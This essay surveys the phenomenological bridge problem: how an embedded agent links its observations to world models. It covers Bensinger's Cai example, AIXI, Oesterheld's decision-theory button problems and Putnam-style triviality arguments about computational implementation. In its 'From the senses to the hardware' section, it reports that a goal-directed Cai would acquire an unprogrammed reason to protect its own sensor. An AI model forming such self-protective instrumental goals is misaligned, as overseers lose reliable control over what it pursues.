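# Can the problem of phenomenological bridges be solved in general?

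## What is a phenomenological bridge?

A phenomenological bridge is a link between an agent's own observations or computations and physical states in its world model. A world model is a complete hypothesis about the physical world that makes no reference to the agent's point of view. An agent that regards itself as part of the physical world needs such links because its theories are about things like atoms, while its evidence consists of things like colours. Rob Bensinger named the problem in *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), drawing on ideas from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The problem belongs to agent foundations, the study of what reasoning and choice are for an idealised agent, and work on it borrows heavily from the philosophy of computation. Researchers disagree about whether it has a general solution. Caspar Oesterheld doubted in 2017 that it does, because there may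 be no fact about which physical process runs which algorithm.

### Cai and the coloured patches

Bensinger explains the problem through an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai receives a sequence of patches, each cyan, magenta or yellow, and has to predict the next ones. So far it has received CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY. Cai starts by assuming that it lives in a cellular automaton, a grid of tiles that change step by step according to fixed local rules. The grid is three tiles by three, every tile is white, black or grey, and diagonal neighbours don't affect each other. Cai thinks it is the black tile in the middle. Only four neighbours can affect it, so it guesses that each group of four colours is one reading of them, in the order south, west, north, east.

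This theory does not yet include colour. Suppose it predicts that the northern tile will be grey at the next step, and a cyan patch arrives. Without a rule that connects tiles to patches, the patch counts neither for nor against the prediction. To update its confidence in a world model W by Bayes' rule, Cai needs the likelihood P(o | W), the probability of the observations o if the model is true. But W assigns probabilities only to arrangements of tiles. Cai can compute P(o | W, b), where b is a bridge, so its evidence always bears on a world model and a bridge together.

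Bensinger describes the mismatch as a type error, the programmer's term for trying to combine incompatible kinds of data. Renaming the tiles "cyan", "yellow" and "magenta" would not fix it, because a cyan that Cai perceives and a cyan that Cai supposes to exist would still be different kinds of thing, and something would have to match them up.

Bensinger calls a bridge a "bridge hypothesis" when an agent holds it as an uncertain belief that evidence can revise. He gives Cai two hypotheses to choose between, each combining a bridge with a physics. Hypothesis A has a simple bridge, in which black tiles look cyan, white tiles yellow and grey tiles magenta, in every direction. Its physics is complicated. Adjacent grey and white tiles exchange shades, except that a white tile with a white tile on one side and a grey one on the other turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white,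 but stays black if it touches a third white tile.

Hypothesis B keeps only the first law, that adjacent grey and white tiles swap shades, but its bridge is more complex. Colours match tiles as before, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan.

Working through both sets of rules by hand gives the histories below. The bottom row and Cai stay black throughout, and every other tile omitted from the table is white.

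| Reading | Colours (S, W, N, E) | Tiles under Hypothesis A | Tiles under Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C Y Y M | east grey | east grey |
| 2 | C Y Y Y | north-east grey | north-east grey |
| 3 | C Y C M | north black, east grey | north and east grey |
| 4 | C Y Y Y | north-east grey | north-east and north-west grey |
| 5 (not yet seen) | A: C Y C M; B: C M C M | north black, east grey | north, east and west grey |

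The packages agree on all sixteen patches that Cai has seen and first differ on the eighteenth, which is yellow if A is right and magenta if B is. Cai's choice of bridge therefore affects what it should expect to see. To predict that patch's color before seeing it, Cai would have to weigh a complicated bridge against complicated laws. If there were no limit on the bridge's complexity, even a universe made of one apricot could account for all of Cai's experience.

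### From the senses to the hardware

So far Cai has linked its senses to its surroundings. It also has to link its computations to whatever runs them. A single black tile cannot perform those computations, so either Cai computes somewhere outside the grid, or the grid has much finer structure than Cai thinks.

*Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes a larger Cai made of many small tiles. It has a sensor on its left side, a motor on its right, and other parts that correspond to its hypotheses and goals. If this Cai wants the world to contain more grey tiles and knows what each of its parts does, it can work out that a broken sensor would make its actions less suited to its surroundings and so lead to fewer grey tiles. It then has a reason to protect the sensor, even though nobody programmed that reason in.

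Besides linking the world to the senses, a bridge hypothesis can connect a decision to the movement that follows it, or an agent's reading of its own memory use to the conclusion that the universe contains a machine with at least that much memory. It can also be a claim that a sensation is identical to a certain physical state. Bensinger uses "phenomenological" for an agent's model of its own internal data, whatever that data is like. Although the word suggests consciousness, his argument does not require Cai to feel anything.

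Even an agent with very good instruments needs bridges. Bensinger imagines an AI that decodes its visual field into ones and zeros, puts its own chips under a microscope, and finds transistors with two voltages. The gap is then about as narrow as it can get, but the AI still has to find out whether the positive voltage corresponds to the 1 or the 0.

Designers could instead build the bridge into the agent as an axiom that it cannot revise. Bensinger objects that designers are not certain how the agent's internal states arise from physics, and that its hardware may change after they finish building it. If the hardware did change, the agent would keep relying on the bridge even if it were no longer true.

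### A reasoner outside its world

The best-known idealisation of learning from data leaves bridge hypotheses out. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts a sequence of bits by consulting every computer program at once. Shorter programs count for more, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Programs that fail to reproduce the data drop out, and the survivors vote on the next bit. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the probability of a string x, up to a constant factor, as

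ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits.

The method is attractive because a weighted mixture of predictors never does much worse than any of its members. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, shows that on every sequence, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds a member's by at most −log w, where w is that member's initial weight. If a 100-bit program describes the data perfectly, the mixture's total loss is at most about 100 bits. But no computer can run the method. Sterkenburg adapts an argument of Hilary Putnam's to show that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can construct a computable sequence that it never learns by choosing, at each step, a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less.

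In *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), Bensinger makes a separate complaint about how AIXI's design divides the agent from its environment, and he says explicitly that the fault is not the method's uncomputability. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which uses Solomonoff's kind of prediction to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Its design treats agent and environment as two machines that interact only by passing symbols back and forth. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Bensinger calls such reasoners Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body can each exist without the other.

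Suppose an anvil is falling towards the computer that runs a Cartesian Cai. Cai may know all about the anvil, including its weight, its path and what it does to circuits. But its hypotheses are all programs that print the next colour, and they differ only in which colour they print. Cai therefore expects to see a colour after the impact, because none of its hypotheses includes the possibility that Cai will stop running.

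Wyeth and Hutter point out, however, that the probabilities in these models can add up to less than one, because the interaction may end. One could read the missing probability as a chance of death. But Cai has little reason to assign that probability to the moment of impact, because its past data contain no endings. Other things equal, a program that matches the data so far and then stops at the anvil is longer than one that matches the same data and continues.

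A commenter on *Building Phenomenological Bridges* pointed out that AIXI might acquire a bridge without being designed to. Its favoured program might simulate a whole world and then apply a function, which would serve as the bridge, to find AIXI's own machine in that world and read off its inputs. But if an anvil destroyed the machine, the function would have nothing to find, and AIXI would have to fall back on some other model of its inputs. The candidate models all match its past inputs, so its prior would determine what it expects after the anvil falls, whatever it has learned about its hardware.

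Another commenter, under *The Problem with AIXI*, imagined the agent running on several machines in different places that share their data. The agent could notice that whenever one machine breaks, it can no longer see or act in that place, and extrapolate to losing all of them. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that such an agent must be reckless with its own body. But the agent can only learn this by living through partial losses, and an agent whose only machine is crushed by an anvil would not have that chance.

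AIXI also has trouble with worlds that contain agents like itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below, which excludes a world with a second AIXI because AIXI's own behaviour does not meet that condition. Wyeth and Hutter think well of a variant, reflective AIXI, that removes this obstacle by giving the agent and its candidate environments access to the same special oracle. This is progress on what the agent can represent, but the agent still receives its percepts directly from the environment, so the designer never has to say where in the world the agent is.

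### Learning a bridge and stating a rule

Bensinger calls the missing method naturalized induction, in which a reasoner learns from data while treating itself as part of the physical world. *Naturalized Induction* breaks the project into subproblems, including finding reasonable prior probabilities for bridge hypotheses.

One task is to learn a good bridge in the agent's own world. Cai is doing this when it waits for the eighteenth patch. People have done it too. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood, and people had to open skulls and use microscopes to learn that they think with their brains. The task can be hard, but a bad bridge tends to produce bad predictions eventually, which helps the learner.

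The other task is to state a rule that determines whether, and where, the world described by any given model contains any given algorithm. In the discussion under Bensinger's first post, one commenter wrote the rule as a function F. For the word "Me", F would return some configuration of billiard balls in a Newtonian world model and a region of the universal wavefunction in a quantum one. The commenter proposed to work out the values of F as each model came up, but another participant replied that defining F is "the big problem".

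Learning a bridge that predicts well does not produce F, so it does not remove Oesterheld's doubt about F. Cai can use the colours it sees to learn which of its bridges predict well, but not to learn what would count as Cai in a universe with other laws, or whether some distant process that never sends it a signal is a second Cai. A reasoner that compares whole worlds needs such answers before it can use the data, because it has to know what it would observe in each world.

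### Algorithm, automaton, implementation

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for getting from an input to a result. The simplest mathematical model of something that follows one is the finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with finitely many states and a table saying which state follows which. Take an automaton that keeps track of whether it has received an even or an odd number of 1s. It needs two states, EVEN and ODD, and its table has four lines:

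| Current state | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 0 | EVEN |
| EVEN | 1 | ODD |
| ODD | 0 | ODD |
| ODD | 1 | EVEN |

A bedside lamp with a push-button that turns it on and off can implement the automaton. Dark stands for EVEN and lit for ODD. If we divide time into seconds, a second with one press stands for the input 1 and a second without a press stands for the input 0. Everything the lamp does then matches a line of the table, and anyone who starts with the lamp dark can use it to check parity.

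Implementation is the relation between a physical system and an algorithm or automaton that the system runs. The usual first attempt to define it uses a map f from physical states and inputs to abstract ones. The system implements the automaton if, whenever an input i takes it from physical state s to physical state s′, the automaton's transition table leads from f(s) to f(s′) on input f(i). The map groups many physical possibilities under one label, as "dark" covers an enormous number of arrangements of atoms.

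The match is also only approximate. A lamp, for example, matches its table only until the bulb burns out. Bensinger observes that physical computers behave like abstract ones in the sense that heaps of apples behave like numbers, which stops being true when someone cuts up the apples.

This definition requires a map but doesn't restrict which one. This hardly matters for the lamp, because anybody would pick dark and lit as its states. But F has to work for every physical system and every automaton, including systems that nobody built for a purpose and have no button or bulb to suggest what their states are.

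## What does the sceptic claim, and what would a general solution have to do?

Oesterheld approaches the problem from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and desires. In *Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory* (2017), he argues that the two best-known theories of choice both depend on phenomenological bridges, though he usually defends one of them. Both theories assume an agent already has probabilities for its world models. An agent inside the physical world can get those probabilities only by working out which worlds could contain it, and Oesterheld doubts that there is a general way to do that.

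### Two theories of choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best causal effects. Suppose that an agent has observed o and places a value U(w) on each world model w. It compares its available actions by computing one of these sums over all the world models it considers:

EDT: choose the action a that maximises Σ P(w | a, o) · U(w)

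CDT: choose the action a that maximises Σ P(w | do(a), o) · U(w)

The "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that we set the action to a as if from outside and then update only what the action causes. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) traces the disagreement to facts that the agent cannot see but that may influence both its action and the outcome. For each such fact s, an EDT agent uses P(s | a), the probability of s given action a, while a CDT agent uses P(s), which stays the same whatever the agent does.

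EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because doing so is evidence that the million is there. A CDT agent takes both, because its choice cannot change what the predictor has already done.

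Everitt and colleagues also describe a case that makes EDT look worse. A parasite makes its hosts attracted to cats, so petting a kitten is evidence of infection. An EDT agent leaves the kitten alone, although petting it would be pleasant and would not cause the infection, while a CDT agent pets it. Oesterheld does not think such cases refute EDT.

Before either formula can work, somebody has to connect a and o to w. The designers of a chess program can avoid this, because they can treat the program as separate from the game and state directly how likely each result is after each move. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) gives similar formulas for agents that reason about predictors, but there the agent's probability distribution already includes its observation and action as variables. A world model like Cai's describes only tiles, so it has no such variables until a bridge supplies them.

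### Five worlds and two buttons

This looks easy in Oesterheld's first example. An agent considers five world models, w₁ to w₅, gives each a prior probability of 1/5, and then observes o. Two worlds contain no agents and a third contains no agent that observes o, so all three drop to probability 0. The remaining worlds, w₄ and w₅, rise to 1/2 each. Suppose the only agent observing o in w₄ performs action a₁, and the only one in w₅ performs a₂. Then P(w₄ | a₁, o) = 1 and P(w₅ | a₂, o) = 1. If w₄ is the better world, an EDT agent performs a₁, since doing so is conclusive evidence that it lives in w₄.

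The example stipulates which worlds contain an agent that observes o. A real agent would have only a physical description of each world, and would have to recognise itself in that description.

Oesterheld sets aside a related question from anthropics, the study of how to reason from one's own existence. The question is whether containing more agents that observe o makes one world more probable than another. The bridge has to come first, because nobody can count those agents without a way to recognise them.

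He then gives two problems in which the bridge can determine whether you should press a button. In One Button Per Agent, two similar agents with the same goals live in separate rooms, each with a button. The first agent's button creates 1 unit of value and the second agent's destroys 50. You are sure that the first agent is an instantiation of you, meaning a physical process that counts as being you, but you aren't sure about the second. One Button Per World has the same payoffs, but the agents live in two different possible worlds, only one of which is actual. Again, you are sure only that the first agent, the one in world 1, counts as you.

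| Problem | Theory | If the second agent counts as you | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent | EDT | don't press | don't press |
| One Button Per Agent | CDT | don't press | press |
| One Button Per World | EDT | don't press | press |
| One Button Per World | CDT | don't press | press |

If you are a CDT agent in One Button Per Agent and the second agent counts as you, you might be either agent, and with even odds the expected effect of pressing is (1 − 50)/2 = −24.5. If the second agent does not count as you, you are certainly the first agent and pressing gains 1. Oesterheld compares the problem to Newcomb's problem, where pressing corresponds to taking both boxes and the second agent corresponds to a simulation that the predictor runs.

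An EDT agent refrains from pressing under either bridge if the two agents' choices are strongly correlated, because its own pressing would be evidence that the other agent had pressed too, for a total of −49. With these payoffs, even a weak correlation would be enough. If pressing raises the probability that the other agent presses by r, its expected value relative to refraining is 1 − 50r, which is negative when r exceeds 1/50.

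An EDT agent cannot rely on correlation in One Button Per World. If the agent in world 2 is not an instantiation of you, your existence shows that world 2 is not actual, and you can safely press the button. If that agent is an instantiation of you, both worlds remain possible, and the chance of losing 50 outweighs the chance of gaining 1.

Oesterheld considers only an agent that is sure of its bridge, but the calculation for an uncertain agent is short. Give the worlds equal priors, and let q be your credence that the second agent counts as you, whichever world is actual. Assume also that your choice is no evidence about which world is actual. You are certain to exist in world 1, and have probability q of existing in world 2. Updating on your existence gives world 1 a probability of 1/(1 + q) and world 2 a probability of q/(1 + q), so the expected value of pressing is

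(1 − 50q)/(1 + q).

Not pressing is worth 0, so you should press only if q is below 1/50. Pressing is worth about 0.5 at q = 1% and about −3.6 at q = 10%. Even an agent that is 97% sure its counterpart is somebody else should not press the button.

### Oesterheld's doubt

Since a small change in q can reverse the decision, it matters which bridge is right. Oesterheld suspects that none is, mainly because claims about whether a particular process implements a particular algorithm "can't be objectively true or false". There also seems to him to be no way to test them. He offers these reasons in two sentences, as suspicions, and thinks people should investigate further whether the problem is hopeless. In the meantime, he explores a way of making decisions without bridges.

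One Button Per World illustrates the problem with testing. The agent in world 1 sees the same room and the same button whether or not its counterpart in world 2 counts as an instantiation of it, so no measurement in world 1 could settle whether the counterpart does.

By the same arithmetic, learning that you exist should raise your credence that the second agent counts as you from q to 2q/(1 + q). A credence of 10% becomes about 18%, because you were more likely to exist if either world could contain you. This is odd, since you have learned nothing about either agent's hardware. An agent that reasoned like this about many worlds would come to favour generous bridges merely because it would exist in more places under them.

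Oesterheld also considers a practical way to link processes to algorithms, in which a process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output. We could measure this correlation, but he thinks the approach overlooks internal differences. For example, insertion sort puts each item into its place among those already sorted, while merge sort divides the list, sorts the halves and combines them. The two always produce the same output, but Oesterheld says they have very different "subjective experiences" (the quotation marks are his). He also points out that the dependence between two variables does not reduce to a single number, though requiring a perfect match could avoid this problem.

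The sorting objection depends on what the bridge is for. An agent that only wants to know which events vary with its decision might treat two programs with the same outputs as interchangeable. But an agent updating on o also needs to know which worlds contain something that observes o, and a process's output does not determine what it has observed.

### No fact, no test or no rule

Oesterheld's brief remarks are compatible with several kinds of scepticism. The most radical is that there is no fact about which processes implement which algorithms. If so, P(w | o) often has no correct value, because there is no fact about whether w contains the agent.

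A commenter on Oesterheld's post also concluded that there would be no objectively correct decision theory, since there would be no objective fact about whether any agents exist. Oesterheld partly agreed. He suggested that decision theories may be like axioms, prior probabilities and ultimate goals, which justify other things but have no justification themselves.

Philosophers still defend views close to this. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that computational descriptions depend on an observer, as maps depend on a mapmaker. Kaplan and Craver had proposed that a good computational model of the mind must correspond to the brain's actual mechanisms. The paper accepts that this correspondence makes the description better, but denies that it makes the brain intrinsically computational in a sense that could ground consciousness. That conclusion is narrower than Oesterheld's doubt. An agent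 looking for itself might not need computation to be intrinsic in that sense, provided that every competent observer would give the same computational description.

There may be a fact that nobody can discover. The same commenter argued for this possibility, saying that a starting point can be correct because of how it relates to reality even if no one can prove it. The example was the axiom that a statement cannot be both true and false in the same way. This seems right, so Oesterheld's point about testing does not by itself support his point about truth.

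It would still leave the agent in difficulty. In One Button Per World, q would stay where the designers set it, apart from the adjustment for existing, and the designers would have no evidence to guide their choice.

Experiments on a system may not reveal that a computational model of it is wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers accounts on which a computational model explains a system by showing how to manipulate and control it. Even these accounts face a version of the worry that systems implement too many computations. With a suitable translation between the model and the system, an intuitively wrong model can give perfect control over the system, relative to every counterfactual question the model covers.

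A milder sceptic grants that there are facts about implementation and that we often know them, but denies that any finite rule covers every case. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) writes such a rule as a function R(S, C), which equals 1 if the system S implements the computation C and 0 otherwise. This sceptic claims that R can have definite values even though nobody can write down a formula for it.

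Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, defends a view of this kind. He holds that a physical system implements a computational model if the model accurately describes it. This requires that the system reliably follow the model's instructions, and that it would also do so in situations that never arise. One of his examples is a model of a two-storey lift with four states, one for each combination of floor and open or closed door. A physical lift implements the model if it has the right buttons and would respond to each of them, in each state, as the model's table requires.

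But Rescorla does not offer this as a definition in simpler terms. He relies on our existing ability to turn a program or diagram into a list of states and transitions, and on how scientists use their models. He doubts that implementation has non-circular necessary and sufficient conditions, and notes that "cause", "person" and "knowledge" don't seem to have them either. People recognise causes and persons without a definition, so he can consistently hold that lifts and laptops really implement models.

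This last kind of scepticism is the least damaging for an agent, because its designers might train it on examples, much as people learn the word "person", instead of giving it a formula. This approach would run into trouble in worlds with unfamiliar laws, where no one has examples to give it and there is no scientific practice to consult.

### What a general solution has to do

A general solution would be a way to compute F, the function that takes a world model and an algorithm and returns the places, if any, where that world runs the algorithm. It should at least get the clear cases right. Ritchie and Piccinini (2018), in *Computational implementation*, begin by observing that digital computers compute and rocks do not, "Or so it seems." Oesterheld treats it as uncontroversial that a world of only rocks contains no agents. But Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that, on a simple account of implementation,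 even a rock runs every finite-state automaton. If that were true, the two supposedly agentless worlds in Oesterheld's example might contain agents, and observing o would not rule those worlds out.

Rocks remain a standard test for new proposals. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) denies that a rock computes its own trajectory, because the rock lacks the physical organisation of a computer. In a computer, that organisation makes some features reliably realise abstract states, and the dynamics preserve the transitions between those states. Moving bodies that obey the same mechanics as a rock can form a computer if their paths are constrained so that their collisions perform logical operations.

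F also has to work under any physics that the agent considers, which rules out some otherwise sensible conditions. One example is the condition that anything running a word processor must take keystrokes as input and produce written text. In *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, Sprevak (2012) grants that a condition of this kind would rule out a brick wall running Microsoft Word. But a cellular automaton has no keystrokes or written text, so it could never meet the condition, even if its tiles reproduced the program faithfully.

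The rule has to be equally general about algorithms. David Chalmers proposes translating every kind of computation into automata whose states are lists of separate parts. Sprevak objects that the translation loses distinctions that matter. For instance, a Turing machine has a tape that holds data and a separate mechanism that reads and changes it, but the translation turns both into entries in one list.

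Boundaries and levels of detail are harder to settle. An agent's instantiation might include its camera or only its processor, and its algorithm might be "sort the list" or merge sort in particular. Rescorla describes a case that he thinks has no determinate answer. Many abstract machines have memory locations, which we can match either to fixed places in the hardware or to addresses whose physical position changes as the computer runs. He considers this indeterminacy harmless, because a computer designer can stipulate whichever reading is useful. But it would matter to you in One Button Per World if the second agent counted as you on one reading and not on the other, because the stipulation would then determine whether pressing was worth 1 or −24.5.

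Inputs and outputs need a meaning that does not come from an outside interpreter. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes a device that computes either AND or OR, depending on the system that uses its output. A circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high would behave like this. If high means 1, the circuit computes AND. If high means 0, it computes OR, because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Engineers know which convention they chose, but a bare world model does not include it as a separate fact.

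Copies can also be faulty. Everitt and colleagues note that an environment that contains an agent may alter the agent's algorithm, so that it does not carry out the actions it planned. For example, one of the agent's memory cells might fail. If F accepted only perfect matches, it would find no instantiation in worlds where the cell had failed, and the agent would conclude that its memory must be intact. If F allowed any departure from the algorithm, it would find the agent in rocks again. F must also specify how to treat partial copies, such as one paused halfway through a calculation.

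Duplicates raise a problem of counting. Some computers run every step on two processors in case one fails, and an agent on such a machine could be counted as one instantiation or two. Suppose w₄ contains this machine and w₅ an ordinary one. An agent that weighted worlds by the number of its copies would give w₄ a probability of 2/3 if the machine counts as running two copies and 1/2 if it counts as running one. Anthropics might determine whether to weight worlds this way, but F would still have to supply the number of copies.

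Implementation might come in degrees, which would suit damaged copies well. F would then return numbers between 0 and 1, whereas R returns only 0 or 1. But being 2% sure that a process is you is different from being sure that it is 2% you. Bayes' rule covers the first case and gives the break-even point in One Button Per World. It does not determine how a partial instantiation should count as evidence that you exist, so a solution with degrees would need another principle to convert them into probabilities.

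Finally, an agent with limited time and memory has to be able to use the rule. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* points out that if we can know R by computational means alone, R must be computable. A rule can be exactly defined and still not be computable. For example, some cellular automata can run any program. No algorithm can always determine whether a given pattern will ever appear in them, because it would also solve Turing's halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops. "This world contains an instantiation of me at some time" could therefore have a precise meaning and still be impossible to check in general. A usable rule would have to include approximations.

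### Sprevak's three desiderata

Sprevak asks for less, because he wants an account of implementation that cognitive science can use to explain the mind by the computations the brain performs. He has three desiderata. The account should be clear. It should avoid triviality arguments, which conclude that nearly every physical system implements nearly every computation. And it should have a naturalistic foundation, meaning that it explains implementation without mentioning anything mental, such as people's beliefs or interests. Sprevak uses "realism about computation" for the view that such an explanation is possible, and "anti-realism" for the view that the explanation must mention something mental.

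Avoiding triviality is part of getting the clear cases right, and the naturalistic foundation corresponds to doing without an outside interpreter. The demand for clarity is weaker than the one an agent's designers would make, because Sprevak accepts that science will end up with some basic concepts that nobody can define in other terms, as long as we understand them, whereas a programmer writing F would need something a machine can apply. Cognitive science also does not have to find minds in universes with other laws, or decide how many copies of a mind a machine contains.

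The agent's task is easier than the cognitive scientist's in one respect. Cognitive scientists want to know which computations a brain performs, and a single machine may implement many at once. An agent only has to look for its own algorithm and can ignore whatever else the same matter might be computing.

Sprevak finds that each desideratum is easy to meet alone and any two are fairly easy to meet together, but meeting all three is hard. The usual definition by maps, which worked for the bedside lamp, seems clear and mentions no minds, but Putnam's rock also satisfies it. We could exclude the rock by letting our interests determine which maps count, but implementation would then depend on minds, and cognitive science would be explaining the mind by something that already presupposes minds. An agent would run into the difficulty sooner. To find itself in a world model, it would first have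 to find the people whose interests determine which maps count, and in that model they are arrangements of particles too.

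## Can every physical system be read as running every algorithm?

The definition by maps is known as the simple mapping account. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, states it in two parts. A physical system P implements a computational model M just in case:

1. there is a way of grouping P's microphysical states into types, and a function f that assigns a state of M to each type; and
2. whenever P is in a state of type p₁, and M's table leads from f(p₁) to m₂, P goes into a state of some type p₂ with f(p₂) = m₂.

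Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, likes the account because it adds no assumptions to the mathematical theory of computation. He also points out that the map covers only the states the system actually goes through, and Hilary Putnam's proof relies on this.

### Putnam's rock

Putnam published the proof in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). It applies to open systems, which are systems that their surroundings can affect. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), Chalmers works through the proof for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. The automaton has no inputs and two states, A and B. It alternates between them, so in seven steps it goes through ABABABA.

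Putnam first assumes that the rock is never in the same total state twice. A total state specifies the rock's physical make-up in perfect detail. Light and gravity from some natural clock are always reaching the rock, so it always differs at least slightly from how it was before.

He then divides the seven minutes into one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the set of total states the rock passes through from 12:00 until just before 12:01, s₂ the set for the next minute, and so on up to s₇. Since no total state recurs, these sets do not overlap.

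Finally, he defines the rock as being in state a if its total state belongs to s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in state b if it belongs to s₂, s₄ or s₆. If f maps a to A and b to B, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton's table requires.

Putnam also argues that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b. He imagines an observer who can do any calculation and knows that the rock is in a at some moment, and which fields are acting on its surface. Because these fields must join continuously with the fields inside, the observer can work out the rock's exact total state. If the observer also knows what will reach the rock from outside afterwards, they can use the laws of nature to deduce that the rock will go into b. Chalmers thinks Putnam isn't entitled to include these later outside influences, because they are not part of state a.

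Chalmers says some critics misread Putnam's proof when they complain that its states change over time. The state a is a fixed collection of total states, and Putnam uses the clock only to specify which ones are in it. If the rock returned next year to exactly how it was at half past the third minute, it would be in a again.

The proof works for any automaton. Suppose we want the rock to run a traffic-light automaton with three states, where Red leads to Green, Green to Amber, and Amber back to Red.

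| Minute starting | Rock's states | Two-state automaton | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s₁ | A | Red |
| 12:01 | s₂ | B | Green |
| 12:02 | s₃ | A | Amber |
| 12:03 | s₄ | B | Red |
| 12:04 | s₅ | A | Green |
| 12:05 | s₆ | B | Amber |
| 12:06 | s₇ | A | Red |

Now Red corresponds to s₁, s₄ or s₇, Green to s₂ or s₅, and Amber to s₃ or s₆. The rock runs both automata during the same seven minutes. For a run of a thousand steps, we cut the seven minutes into intervals of 0.42 seconds. In every case we write down the run we want, label the intervals in that order, and group the intervals with the same label.

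### Why the number of states is enough

Curtis-Trudel gives the general form of the argument, using a technique from mathematical logic called Push-Through. Let M have a set of states S_M and a transition function T_M. Take any set S_P of physical state-types with the same number of members, and let f pair the members of the two sets one to one. Then define a transition function on the physical side:

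T_P(s) = s′ exactly when T_M(f(s)) = f(s′).

The physical types now have the same structure as the automaton, by definition. The only empirical assumption is that every physical system has infinitely many microphysical states in any stretch of time, so there are always enough to group into types.

But Push-Through does not guarantee that the system follows T_P. Suppose a rock passes through states x, y and z in that order, and the automaton goes through 1, 2 and 3. If we pair x with 1, y with 3 and z with 2, then T_P leads from x to z, but the rock goes from x to y. Putnam avoids this by choosing the pairing to fit the rock's actual history. His method works for any system that passes through at least as many total states as the run has steps, without repeating any.

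Schweizer says that a related theorem is essentially a variant of Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that we can learn only about the structure of the world from physics. Newman replied that any large enough collection of things can be given any structure, so knowing only that the world has a certain structure would amount to knowing how many things it contains.

Some worlds are too small for Putnam's method. Under Hypothesis A, Cai's three-by-three grid starts in one arrangement and then alternates forever between two others, y and z. It cannot run the traffic light, because if y is Green then z has to be Amber, and y would have to be Red when it recurs. Chalmers grants that some real systems might also repeat themselves, but thinks the result would still be strong if every system that doesn't repeat itself implemented every automaton.

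### The pail and the wall

Ian Hinckfuss made an earlier argument of this kind in the 1970s. Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* describes it as the claim that a bucket of water in the sun can implement the functional organisation of a human being, if we group its states suitably. The claim concerns one very complicated organisation, and it is plausible partly because so much is going on among the water molecules. It could be true even if the match were a coincidence that soon ended. Putnam's claim is much broader and comes with a proof.

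In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture first published in 1990, John Searle (2002) claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He adds that a big enough wall would run any program, including any that the brain runs.

Searle does not prove this, and he words the general claim in two ways. In the lecture, he says that for any program there is some sufficiently complex object that implements it under some description. An ordinary computer would be enough to make that true. In a 1992 book, which Shagrir quotes, he says that any sufficiently complex object implements any program under some description. He needs this second version for his claim about the wall.

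Jack Copeland proved a version of the stronger claim in 1996. He labels parts of an object as registers, the places where a computer holds data. For any algorithm and any object with enough distinguishable parts, some labelling makes the object satisfy a full specification of the algorithm and of a machine to run it. This works only if a register can be in different parts of the object at different times.

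The result is much easier to get if registers can move. Cai's grid always contains white, black and grey tiles. If white means Red, black means Green and grey means Amber, we can place the traffic light's single register on a white tile at the first step, a black one at the second and the grey one at the third, then repeat. The grid now runs the traffic light algorithm, which it could not do with Putnam's fixed labels.

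Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a finite period every open system implements the trace of an automaton executing a particular program. The trace is the sequence of states the automaton goes through on that occasion, whereas the automaton's table also covers what it would do on other occasions.

### Automata with inputs

Putnam's main proof doesn't cover the parity automaton that the bedside lamp implements, because that automaton has inputs. Putnam accepts that we can't map inputs and outputs as freely as internal states. For automata with inputs, he proves only that any system with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour.

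This would still be a surprising result. Chalmers describes a machine that outputs 0 whatever number you give it, and another that does a long calculation to check whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. On Putnam's view, anything that implements the first machine also implements the second. Similarly, any device that sorts lists correctly would be running both insertion sort and merge sort, so the kind of internal difference that Oesterheld thought his correlation measure would miss would not exist.

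Whether requiring inputs excludes rocks, which have no keyboards or eyes, depends on what counts as an input. Shagrir explains that if an input is whatever plays a certain functional role, we can treat inputs much like internal states, and almost every object implements every automaton again. If inputs have to be physical events of a particular kind, rocks are excluded, but only because of what is connected to them. A rule that has to work under any physics can't exclude rocks this way.

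### What would be lost

Philosophers call the conclusion of these arguments unlimited pancomputationalism, the view that every physical system performs every computation. Limited pancomputationalism holds only that every system performs at least one. That weaker view is not a problem for an agent looking for itself, because a rock that runs some simple automaton need not be running the agent.

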